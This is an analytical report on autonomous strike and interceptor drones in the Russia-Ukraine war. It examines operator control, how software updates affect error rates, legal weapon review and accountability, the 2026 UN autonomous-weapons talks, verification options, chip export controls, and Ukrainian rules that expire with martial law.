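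David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has suggested that an operator could set six moral variables, in order of priority, for a drone to follow on its mission. Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian military researcher, told the Russian-language outlet RTVI that software would probably follow the laws of war better than people have, but that people would certainly switch such a code off when it suited them. Chris Cole of the campaign group Drone Wars UK objects that software can't tell a combatant from a civilian or weigh deaths against military gain.

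Software might well be better than people at following fixed rules, such as never attacking a vehicle with a visible red cross. But it can't settle the cases Reed's class argued over, such as whether an armed man carrying a stretcher is a medic. A person watching him may not know either, but can hold fire and look again.

### What frequent updates do to the operator

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* explains that soldiers can limit a weapon's effects only if they can predict how it will behave. Machine learning makes this harder, and so do frequent updates, because the operator's experience may be with an earlier version of the drone's software.

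In the earlier example, a retrained model corrected 500 of its 1,000 old errors and introduced 300 new ones. Suppose an operator who checks the labels catches 80 percent of familiar mistakes and 20 percent of unfamiliar ones. With the old version, 200 errors get past the operator. With the new one, 100 of the 500 remaining familiar errors and 240 of the 300 new ones get past, for a total of 340. The operator and the software together let through more errors after the update, even though the software alone makes fewer.

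Once the operator has learned to recognize the new mistakes, only 160 errors get past them, and the update is worthwhile. If learning takes three weeks and a new version arrives every week, the operator may never finish learning one version's mistakes before the next arrives. The developer could shorten the learning by sending each version with pictures of things it gets wrong that the previous version got right. Comparing the two versions image by image already produces those pictures.

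Commanders who set search areas have the same problem. The detector in the earlier example flagged mostly military vehicles as long as an area had fewer than 18 civilian vehicles for each military one. If an update that recognises striped trucks also doubles the false-alarm rate, that limit falls to nine. On a road with 12 civilian vehicles for each military one, the military share of flags would drop from 60 to 43 percent. A commander who had used the detector safely on that road for a month would have no reason to suspect the drop unless somebody passed on the new false-alarm rate.

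### The argument from survival

Ukrainians who favour more autonomy argue that a country fighting for its existence can't give up an advantage its enemy may use. Ukraine's need is real because it is short of soldiers. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week and that frontline units are at 50 to 60 percent of authorised strength. Hoskins accepts part of the argument, saying that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible" and that international law will always clash with this to some extent.

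The laws of war apply equally to defenders and aggressors, so being attacked doesn't determine which weapons a country may lawfully use. The argument that Ukraine needs autonomy to survive is much stronger for some uses than for others. It supports interceptors, which attack machines over Ukrainian territory, and target lock, which makes a drone more likely to hit a target its pilot has already chosen. The argument is weaker for area search over empty trenches, because the software still confuses the two armies' vehicles, and weakest for area search over occupied towns, where most of the people at risk are Ukrainian civilians.

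Ukraine's official position is unclear. UNITED24 Media says that the Defence Ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception, but also that the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons. According to The Cipher Brief, the Octopus interceptor's design doesn't require anyone to approve each interception, so either the rules have exceptions or crews aren't allowed to use the drone's full autonomy.

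Reports about strike drones also conflict. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) that Hornets had struck targets in occupied Mariupol "without human intervention". BILD reported that an operator approves the Hornet's target over Starlink. A drone that locks on to an approved target and then dives without a link would fit both descriptions.

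### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose a drone destroys a civilian van. If a pilot marked the van, the pilot has to explain why. If the pilot marked an armoured car and the tracker switched to the van, the fault lies mainly in the tracker, unless the pilot knew that this software version often switched targets on crowded roads. If the drone was searching an area and picked its own target, no person chose the van.

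Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a gap in criminal law. He writes that the operators in the Zaporizhzhia strike "selected a target category, not a victim". International criminal law focuses on intent tied to a particular attack, so he thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. Others hold that the commander who deploys a weapon remains responsible for what it does and for the precautions taken beforehand.

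The gap is narrower when the harm was foreseeable. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, it can be enough that a person knew a result would occur "in the ordinary course of events". On the road in the earlier example, after the army had left, a searching drone would have attacked a civilian vehicle on 87 percent of flights. A commander who launched knowing that the army had left and how often the drone would attack civilians would be hard to excuse, but one who knew neither could claim not to have foreseen the deaths. The law therefore gives commanders some reason not to ask for error rates, and developers some reason not to measure them. Requiring commanders and developers to record these figures before a launch would remove that excuse.

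Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants companies to be liable. A developer who trained a model on mislabelled images of vans has contributed to a mistaken strike on one, perhaps more than anyone in the unit. But the unit may have lowered the confidence threshold or loaded a version the developer had withdrawn. An investigator can't tell these causes apart without knowing the software version and settings on each drone, and the wreckage may be the only record of them.

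A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever any one soldier intended and even if no individual committed a crime. That responsibility may be hard to enforce, because a mistaken strike isn't automatically unlawful and victims have to show that the army failed to take feasible precautions. The Cipher Brief argues that accountability has to be designed into the whole system and can't rest on an operator's last click. That is a fair point about an analyst with 12 seconds per target, who could otherwise be blamed for decisions made by those who set the workload.

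### Does competition make the loss of control inevitable?

Several writers use the word "inevitable", but not all in the same sense. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, call the integration of AI inevitable but propose human control and oversight throughout a weapon's life, so they evidently think humans can keep control. The Cipher Brief says that the limits of human endurance and reaction time, cheap drones and fast data inevitably move operators further from direct control. It also advises militaries to reserve human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions, which implies that they still have a choice.

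Forces have often kept a person in or near the decision, even at some loss of effectiveness. The ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time, and that most operate only where civilians are absent. The Blaze interceptor destroys itself when its link fails, even though it might have finished the attack. Fibre-optic drones also keep the pilot in control, although Ukraine bought them mainly for practical reasons.

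Bode and Watts conclude that further autonomy isn't inevitable, but in their history of air defence, human control shrank in small steps over decades without anyone openly deciding that it should. States can also abandon limits they once accepted. The ICRC cites the ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent for limiting autonomous weapons, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave that treaty because of the threat from Russia.

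Competition makes target lock hard for armies to refuse, since it raises the hit rate and leaves the choice of target with the pilot. The pressure to adopt area search, in which the software picks the target, varies more. Software that confuses civilian and military objects wastes drones as well as killing civilians, so an army has its own reasons to want a pilot. Those reasons weaken once jamming has cut the link and the drone would otherwise crash. Whether the army then lets the software choose depends on how heavily it weighs wrong strikes against right ones. Russia kept launching drones after Ukrainian jamming reportedly cut the links between Russian pilots and their drones over Kyiv.

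## Legal review and international rules for weapons that keep changing

On paper, armies can't decide for themselves how many wrong strikes a new weapon may cause. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions' rules on war, requires each member state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The state's own lawyers and engineers carry out this weapon review. The state doesn't have to publish the result, and no outside body examines it.

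### What a weapon review asks

Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does with blinding lasers. Then they apply general rules, under which a weapon is unlawful if it inflicts unnecessary suffering by its nature, or if its users can't direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. Reviewers judge the weapon by its normal use, because soldiers can misuse any weapon. They can also approve it on conditions.

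For a drone that searches an area, those conditions can matter more than the drone itself. The same detector can be reliable near the trenches and unreliable on a busy road, so a lawyer could reasonably approve the drone for ground that civilians have left but not for the road.

More than 170 states belong to the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel have not joined, though the Pentagon has required reviews of its own weapons since 1974. Membership is weak evidence that a state does reviews. Public lists usually name about 20 states with a standing procedure, most of them Western. Russia has told UN weapons talks that it complies with Article 36, but outsiders can't see who does its reviews or what they cover. If the Ukrainian reading of the Zaporizhzhia wreckage is right, somebody approved software that looks for propane cylinders in a city, which is hard to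 reconcile with a serious review.

A manufacturer seeking codification in Ukraine submits five documents, none of which is a legal assessment. The ministry's lawyers may do one separately, but a drone can apparently get a catalogue number without one. Ukraine also has to review weapons it buys from abroad, even if the seller's government has already reviewed them. If a German company sends Ukraine a new software version, each government may assume the other has checked it.

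### Which updates need a fresh review

Article 36 does not mention modifications. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews covers weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and weapons that it modifies after they have passed a review. Read literally, the second category covers every software update. If each review took one lawyer two weeks, reviewing the 3,400 versions a year estimated earlier for newly codified Ukrainian drones would take about 150 full-time lawyers. If only one version in ten needed a review, about 15 would be enough.

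A workable rule is to repeat the legal review when an update changes anything the earlier review relied on. A patch that moves the control link to new channels normally doesn't require this, since the drone still attacks the same things in the same way. But some drones start searching for targets when the link fails, and if the reviewers assumed this would be rare and the patch makes it common, they need to repeat the review.

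A better tracker for terminal homing usually needs new tests but no new legal review, because a pilot still picks the target and the drone still reaches it within seconds. A new review is needed if the update also extends the lock range from 400 m to 2 km, because reviewers who approved the shorter range haven't considered the longer flight without control or the pilot's poorer view of the target.

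If a drone searches for targets on its own, adding a target class should always require a new legal review. A drone with "locomotive" added to its target profile may attack a train carrying ammunition or one carrying passengers, so reviewers have to check whether it can tell them apart. If the drone only suggests targets, the new class adds another box to the pilot's screen, and a shorter review of how pilots respond to it may be enough.

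Retraining without changing the list of classes is the hardest case. As with the striped delivery vans, the drone can in effect gain a new target class. Someone comparing the old and new lists would not notice the change, which would show up only in a test on civilian vehicles.

### Checking every version against fixed limits

Lundgren and Wood cite legal writing on how to review autonomous weapons. One proposal in this field is continuous review, in which lawyers follow a weapon through development and use. In practice, reviewers could approve a weapon within measurable limits. The developer would then test each version against those limits and send it back to the lawyers only if it broke one.

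Suppose the reviewers accept a tracker that slips off its target in at most 2 percent of approaches. By the earlier formula, a developer needs 149 approaches without a slip to show this with 95 percent confidence. With recorded approaches of 16 seconds each, the test takes about 40 minutes, which fits easily into a weekly schedule.

Each update has to be compared with the version the lawyers approved, because small changes add up. If each of ten updates extends the lock range by 10 percent, it grows from 400 m to about 1,040 m, although no single update looks important. Somebody other than the developer also has to hold the test footage, because a developer who fails the test loses a week of sales and could avoid that by dropping the difficult clips.

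### The American directive in 2026

The United States has the most detailed public rules on approving these weapons, in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Under the 2023 edition, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are the same at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, including drones with ordinary target lock, are exempt from this senior review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

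After a weapon has passed its operational tests, any change requires regression testing to show that its critical safety features still work. The directive also requires new testing if machine learning changes how the system operates. The senior officials must review a variant of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved.

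Under these rules, the radio patch and the better tracker would need retesting but no senior approval. The new target class would need senior approval only if the weapon is autonomous and the officials consider the difference substantial. The directive doesn't specify how large a difference is substantial, so a model retrained every week could drift far from the approved version unless someone compares the two. The Pentagon has also cut back the office that would judge whether the retests were realistic.

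The new edition that the White House ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September. In a draft dated 3 November, Lundgren and Wood still quote the 2023 text as the American definition, which suggests but does not prove that the Pentagon missed the deadline.

### What states agreed in Geneva

Additional rules specific to autonomous weapons would require a new agreement. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A day earlier, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) had reported that the United States and Russia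 might prevent an agreement.

The government experts who wrote the text also agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews, a Turkish news site. Their definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this is too broad, because a weapon meant only to hit machines can kill people with falling debris. As they read the definition, an interceptor that chose its own targets over Kyiv would be a lethal autonomous weapon even though it protects the people below.

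In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The United Nations recorded 164 votes for a 2023 resolution that mainly asked for a report, with five states against, including Russia, and eight abstaining, including Israel and China. The votes in favour fell to 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Support recovered in 2026 even though the request was more demanding, but these resolutions aren't binding.

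The CCW's review conference ran from 16 to 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. In 2028 they will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

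The conference settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations objected to "negotiate", its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts must also work by consensus, so any of the CCW's 128 members can block the text, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's reporting.

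The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The conference did leave that option open, but the timetable is slow. The CCW's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, took three years to enter into force after states adopted it in 2003. If states adopted a new one at the end of 2028 and it also took three years, it would take effect at the end of 2031. By then, a developer releasing a software version every week would have produced about 260 more versions.

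### Where the main states stand

Russia led the opposition. Its procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). It also opposed the participation of observers, according to UNN's *The United States, Russia and Israel blocked restrictions on “killer robots”*. Diplomats quoted in the Guardian report accused Russia of acting in bad faith but said the Americans had sought a text everyone could accept.

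The United States still opposed binding rules. In 2025 it had voted against a separate UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before. The American delegation objected that the resolution risked leading down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) also lists Israel as an opponent and describes Israel, the United States and Russia as big arms producers.

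According to LB.ua, Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. That fits its interest in restraining Russia, but a strict rule would also affect its own weapons. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature could forbid attacks like the ones Mykhailo Fedorov described on fuel depots in Crimea, because a commercial depot becomes a military target only through its use.

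Estimates of how many states want a treaty range from more than 95 to over 100. Austria is among the firmest supporters. All parties on its parliament's foreign affairs committee backed a ban on autonomous weapons on 30 November, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026). Other European governments' positions are less clear. Antena 3 reports that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were open to one, and that Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. Both could be true if those three would eventually accept a protocol but didn't want to commit to one yet.

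The treaty's supporters could move the talks to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. States also went outside the CCW to ban cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty reached this way would bind only the states that joined it, which probably wouldn't include Russia or the United States, but it could bind countries that supply drones or components to the war.

### Could anyone check the rules?

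The ICRC and many states want a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limits the targets, area and duration of use for the rest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains why compliance with such rules is difficult to check. Inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured neutron emissions to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. AI has no comparable physical measurement, and current methods for interpreting neural networks can't replace one.

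Two Molniya drones could have the same airframe, camera and computer while one flies to stored coordinates and the other picks its own target. An inspector would have to examine the software to tell them apart, and the finding would hold only until the next update.

| Proposed rule | What an inspector could check | What the next update could change |
|---|---|---|
| Only certain target types | The permitted list, and errors on test footage | Both |
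| No attacks on people | Whether the software ever selects a person in test footage | The result of the test |
| Limited duration | Battery size, or a timer on a separate chip | Nothing, if the limit is in the hardware |
| Limited area | Whether the drone enforces a boundary separately from its recognition software | The position estimate the boundary relies on |
| No unpredictable weapons | Test records for that version | Potentially all of them |

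Rules on duration are the easiest to check because hardware can enforce them. An FPV drone with a 21-minute battery can't search for an hour, whatever its software does. Fuel is a poor limit for long-range drones, since a Geran-5 that reaches Kyiv may still have enough for another hour. They would need a timer that the recognition software can't override.

To check whether a drone complies with the ban on attacking people, an inspector has to run its software and see what it does after it recognises a person. The presence of a "person" class in the software doesn't prove a violation, because a drone that calls off an attack when someone walks into view needs the same class.

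A ban on unpredictable weapons sets no standard until somebody decides how much error is acceptable and under what conditions. It could still lead to a duty to keep records, under which a state would have to show, for each software version, the tests it ran, the error rates it found and where it allows the weapon to fly. A ban on weapons that change their own software after release would be simpler, because investigators could compare the software in a wreck with the version the state released.

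### Inspections and logs

A national authority could realistically check weekly versions of recognition models. Testing one version on about 3,000 different civilian vehicles takes four hours of recorded footage. If 50 developers each released a version every week, the tests would take 200 hours of computing a week, which two machines could handle. The authority would have to keep the footage secret and replace it regularly, because developers could otherwise train on the clips their models had failed.

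Foreign inspections would be much harder to arrange in wartime. Anyone who can run a drone's recognition model can find out which camouflage defeats it, so neither Ukraine nor Russia would give the other access. Even a successful inspection could soon be out of date. If 5 percent of a large stock carried undeclared software, inspectors checking 59 randomly chosen drones would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But at five minutes a drone, ten technicians could load different software onto 500 drones in about four hours after the inspectors left.

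Digital fingerprints, called hashes, would protect more of the secrets. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one line of the file produces a different code. A state could deposit the hash of each version with a neutral body before release, without handing over the software. After a suspicious strike, investigators who recovered the drone's memory could calculate the software's hash and identify the version. The state would then have to produce that version's review and test results.

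This depends on cooperation, and on the memory surviving the explosion. The forensic team in Zaporizhzhia could read the computer's memory because Russia hadn't encrypted it. If such evidence had legal consequences, developers would have another reason to encrypt the memory.

Records made before launch don't depend on recovering the wreckage. For every flight, a unit could log the software version, target profile, search area, time limit and latest error rates. At a kilobyte a launch, the records for all 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine plans to build this year would come to about 3 GB. Crews could falsify their entries, so the launch software would have to create them automatically and send a copy outside the unit. The log would show what the commander had allowed the drone to attack and what error rate they had accepted, but not which object the drone picked.

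Fujimoto and Benz suggest that transparency agreements may be more realistic for now than agreed limits. Governments could, for example, exchange descriptions of their review procedures or report incidents to one another without revealing their recognition models. Such agreements wouldn't restrain a government that wants to use these weapons against cities, but they would make it harder to claim that a bad strike was an unforeseeable fault.

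### Chip controls

Export controls don't require access to the other side's software. A drone that recognises targets needs a small computer, and Western governments have restricted sales of such electronics to Russia since 2022. Jetson Orin modules have still turned up in Russian drones and a cruise missile. They are easy to smuggle because a suitcase could hold hundreds of the bare modules.

Controls of this kind can't restrict one use without restricting the others, because the same computer can match terrain images for navigation, follow a target that a pilot has marked, or search for a target by itself. Tighter limits on small computers would also hurt Ukrainian developers, who mostly use the Raspberry Pi. Chinese companies also make alternatives that Western governments don't control.

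Smuggling raises the price of a module, which matters mainly for cheap drones. If controls doubled that price from $300 to $600, the extra $300 would add 60 percent to the price of a $500 FPV drone, and a commander might fit fewer modules. It would add only 0.6 percent to the price of a $50,000 long-range drone. Chip controls therefore do least to restrain the drones that can fly far enough to search a city.

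## Whether these practices will outlast the war

A ceasefire could change what drone developers do long before a treaty took effect, but it would not affect autonomy, updates and testing equally. Onboard autonomy depends on software and cheap computers that already exist, while frequent updates need fresh footage and a reason to hurry. Light testing in Ukraine depends partly on wartime rules, several of which expire with martial law.

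### The war and the talks in December 2026

Russia and Ukraine were still at war in early December 2026, and Russia was attacking Kyiv daily. American envoys had brought the two sides together in Abu Dhabi on 10–11 November, after an eight-month pause in talks that Glavred's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас* (2026) attributes to the war with Iran. The round ended without a breakthrough, and by 4 December nobody had set a date for the next (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026).

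Davyd Arakhamia, a member of the Ukrainian delegation, said after the talks that a resolution was possible before the end of the year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026). Kyrylo Budanov, who heads Zelensky's office, told reporters that a deal by then would be "simply a miracle". However, he hoped for a working meeting before Christmas, according to Report.az's *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas* (2026).

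Two analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expect a longer wait, according to Soha's *Nga - Ukraine*. Liana Fix thinks that widening the talks from a ceasefire to Europe's whole security order will prolong them, and that Moscow still sees an advantage in bombing Ukraine before winter. Thomas Graham doubts that the two sides can soon narrow their differences over territory and security guarantees. Russia still demands the Donbas, so their caution seems better founded than Arakhamia's hope.

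### Which Ukrainian rules end with martial law

Ukraine's parliament has extended martial law to 29 January 2027, its 21st such vote since the invasion (Kravchenko, *The Verkhovna Rada extended martial law and mobilization for another 90 days*, 2026). Zelensky said in December 2025 that martial law could end only once Ukraine had security guarantees (Gândul, *Ucraina prelungeşte legea marţială şi mobilizarea generală până în ianuarie 2027*, 2026). A ceasefire without guarantees might therefore leave the wartime rules in force.

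The rules for buying drones are the most clearly limited to martial law. Resolution 1275, which governs defence purchases during martial law, contains both the fast drone-buying procedure and the 2025 rule that lets the state accept drones on the manufacturer's certificate. Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, signed an order amending the ministry's supply instruction to shorten supply times, but the instruction's title also limits it to martial law. Parliament's permission for the State Special Communications Service to buy drones for the army has the same limit, according to UNN's *Rada allowed Gosspetsvyaz to buy drones and electronic warfare during martial law*.

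The relaxed flight rules last until three months after martial law ends. According to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense has simplified the rules for using drones*, the ministry exempted single-use drones and drones of up to 15 kg from its flight regulations, and crews of small drones from flight medicals. It also dropped a requirement, which an official called dangerous, to put operators' contact details on their drones. If martial law ended on 29 January, the old rules would return at the end of April. Their return could reduce testing, because units would have more paperwork before each trial flight.

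Procurement rules can outlast their expiry dates. The pilot project for buying drones was due to lapse on 27 March 2025, Ukrinform reported, but the Cabinet moved its procedure into Resolution 1275 before then. However, the end of martial law would revive at least one reform. The Cabinet has postponed until then bringing non-competitive defence contracts into line with NATO standards, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet postpones conclusion of defense contracts under non-competitive procedure*.

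Easier codification may last longer than the rules on buying. Sayenko Kharenko's summary of the March 2026 reform mentions martial law only in connection with the simplified purchase of explosives. The reform also lets manufacturers codify ammunition without demonstration trials if state representatives took part in the preliminary trials and approved how they were done. The ministry's 2026 regulatory plan includes a new codification procedure with no martial-law limit in its title. State inspection of deliveries could therefore return after the war while codification remained easier.

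Software updates would be largely unaffected. The gap that lets developers release new versions without a new approval does not depend on martial law, so it would remain unless the ministry closed it.

### What happens to autonomy

Target lock is the part of onboard autonomy most likely to last. The tracker follows whatever the pilot marks, so it doesn't go out of date when the enemy repaints its vehicles. It is also cheap, and crews already know how to use it. According to Euromaidan Press, at least 200 companies in Ukraine work on military AI, and they would still have products to sell after the war.

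Area search would become outdated faster because it depends on recognising objects. An army can photograph its own vehicles at any time, but after a ceasefire it would see much less of the enemy's. Its detector's error rates would date from the last months of the war and might no longer apply.

The shortage of soldiers would keep area search attractive anyway. After a ceasefire, many soldiers would want to go home, but somebody would still have to watch the front. Walrus, the National Guard developer who sees autonomy as a way to save operators, expected it to be used more widely within 18 months. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, has said Ukraine must win the race for autonomy no later than 2027. Jack, the National Guard programmer, is more cautious and says weapons that search and decide without supervision remain extremely difficult to make reliable at scale.

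### Updates without an enemy

Ukraine built much of its system for improving drones around combat. The NACP describes a March 2026 order that obliges the army to base its drone requirements on battlefield results, but the army would get no new results if the fighting stopped. The army's ranking of drones could keep favouring the models that did best in the last months of the war. The rules described in Ukrinform's *Ukraine eases procurement rules for testing innovative weapons in combat* would also lose their purpose.

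Militaries would also have less reason to hurry. The earlier model of testing time favoured five weeks of tests for a weapon that lasts a year and about eight weeks for one that lasts five years. Even eight weeks is too short for a drone that goes straight into storage, because the military loses no hits while it continues testing.

Stored drones are also slow to update. If an army kept 500,000 drones and a technician needed five minutes to load new software onto each, one update would take about 42,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 20 people. The army would probably update most of the stock only when war seemed close, when it would have the least time for tests.

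Smaller budgets would make it hard to test frequent updates thoroughly. The 299 trials needed to demonstrate 99 percent reliability cost about $150,000, or 5 cents a drone when spread over the 3 million FPV drones Ukraine plans to build in 2026. An army that bought 30,000 drones a year would pay $5 a drone to test one version this way, and about $260 a drone to test a new version every week. It could afford one well-tested version a year, or weekly versions with much lighter testing.

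A sharp slowdown in updates after the jamming stopped would suggest that the adaptation cycle had caused most of them. If developers kept releasing new versions at the same rate, other causes, such as competition between companies, would look more important. But a ceasefire would also end the supply of new footage, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of jamming.

### Exports and joint production

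Foreign customers could replace some of the lost demand. In February 2026, a Ukrainian government commission approved the first export licences for defence companies after resuming its work, and companies can also join ventures in partner countries (Sayenko Kharenko, *Ukraine launches controlled arms exports*, 2026). In July, the Cabinet approved a way for partner countries to buy Ukrainian weapons, which Fedorov, then defence minister, called "the first transparent mechanism for exporting Ukrainian weapons" (Rozouvan, *Ukraine approves mechanism for partner countries to procure Ukrainian weapons*, 2026).

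Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine introduces a controlled arms export framework* (2026) describes a simplified route for contracts worth more than 15 million hryvnias, about $340,000, with countries that have signed a cooperation agreement known as a Drone Deal. The export control service has 30 days to decide. If the ministry or a security agency it consults doesn't reply in time, the transfer counts as approved. Exporters pay a fee of 20 or 30 percent. Zelensky had already criticised companies that built export factories abroad without state approval, and the fee gives other companies a reason to do the same.

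Under the procedure, a state that builds weapons with Ukrainian technology must guarantee that it will tell Ukraine about any changes to their design or software. Baker McKenzie lists no requirement to retest a changed weapon, or for Ukrainian sellers to tell foreign buyers about their own updates. An individual contract could add both requirements.

Under a separate scheme for long-term projects between governments, officials do the main checks while the parties prepare the contract and don't repeat them for each shipment, according to dev.ua. If a developer released a new version every week and shipped drones every month for a year, the buyer would receive 12 different versions after one round of these checks. Exports could also keep updates frequent, since a recognition model trained on Ukrainian fields would need retraining for a desert.

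The American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Ukraine Introduces New Export Control Procedures* (2026) notes that the export procedure applies only during martial law and for a limited period afterwards, and that the government had yet to adopt some of the acts needed to make it work. Companies with factories in partner countries would depend on the procedure less.

### Armies that copy the practice

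The Pentagon has adopted parts of the wartime approach without being at war with Russia. Hegseth's July 2025 memorandum, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, let officers at the rank of colonel buy small drones directly and classed the drones as consumables. Peace in Ukraine would not reverse Hegseth's cuts to the test office either, since the war was not his reason for making them.

Companies in Europe are taking the practice across borders. The Ukrainian datasets that Quantum Systems plans to use would stay useful for some years after a ceasefire, but they contain mostly Russian equipment in Ukrainian landscapes.

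Similar drones have spread further than the methods for improving them. Iran used Shahed-type drones in its 2026 war, and both sides in Sudan's civil war fly attack drones supplied from abroad. A force that buys finished drones doesn't necessarily get developers who can retrain the software. It may keep using the version it received without anyone having measured its error rates on the local terrain.

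### Russia's plans for 2027

Zelensky said in September that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027, citing internal Russian documents obtained by Ukrainian intelligence (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Outsiders can't check the documents, and Ukraine was seeking more air defence from its partners. Even if Russia cut this spending sharply, it would have little reason to leave out onboard computers, because they add so little to the price of a long-range drone.

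UNN reported that Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute forecasts more AI-guided drones and cruise missiles in 2027. He links this to Russia's slowing ground advance, which makes long-range strikes more important to its strategy. The Dan-T is among the cruise missiles getting AI guidance, according to OBOZ.UA. A ceasefire would remove the immediate use for these weapons, but Russia could keep building them as a threat or a reserve.

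Serhii Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, also expects Russia to use large numbers of cheap cruise missiles guided by cameras instead of satellites in 2027. *Rusko hledá způsob, jak obejít ukrajinské systémy elektronického boje a nové technologie* (Levycká, 2026) reports that Russian drones photograph Ukrainian terrain almost daily to prepare for this. The resulting maps would remain useful after a ceasefire because the positions of roads and rivers rarely change.

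Data on how well the weapons find their targets would be harder to replace. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst cited by Kryzhanivska, is among those who see the daytime attacks on Kyiv as tests of AI guidance. He argues that Russia judges the results from footage that civilians post online, and he counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. If he is right, Russia would lose its most realistic test site when the strikes stopped.

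### Signs to watch

| What to watch | Starting point | Sign that wartime practice is continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's drone-buying rules | They last as long as martial law, now until 29 January 2027 | The Cabinet makes them permanent without adding independent tests |
| The new codification procedure | The ministry planned to draft it in 2026 | It doesn't mention software versions or target classes |
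| Pace of codification | About 190 models a month in January–August 2026 | The pace stays near that level after a ceasefire |
| The Pentagon's test office | 45 posts in January 2026, against 126 before the cuts | Staffing stays low even though Congress has demanded enough money |
| Export contracts | Some schemes check a contract once | Contracts don't require tests of each new software version |

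The ministry publishes the number of models it codifies, so the pace is easy to follow. Its count for 2026 was up 52 percent on a year earlier when it reached 1,000 models, according to *1,000 pieces of military equipment, including more than 300 UAVs* (2026), and up 55 percent by the end of August. A fall after the war could mean either stricter approval or fewer new products. The number of applications the ministry rejects would be a better measure of how strict it is.

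Export contracts are harder to follow because companies and governments seldom publish them. A buyer's auditors or parliament may be the first to reveal whether anyone retested an update.
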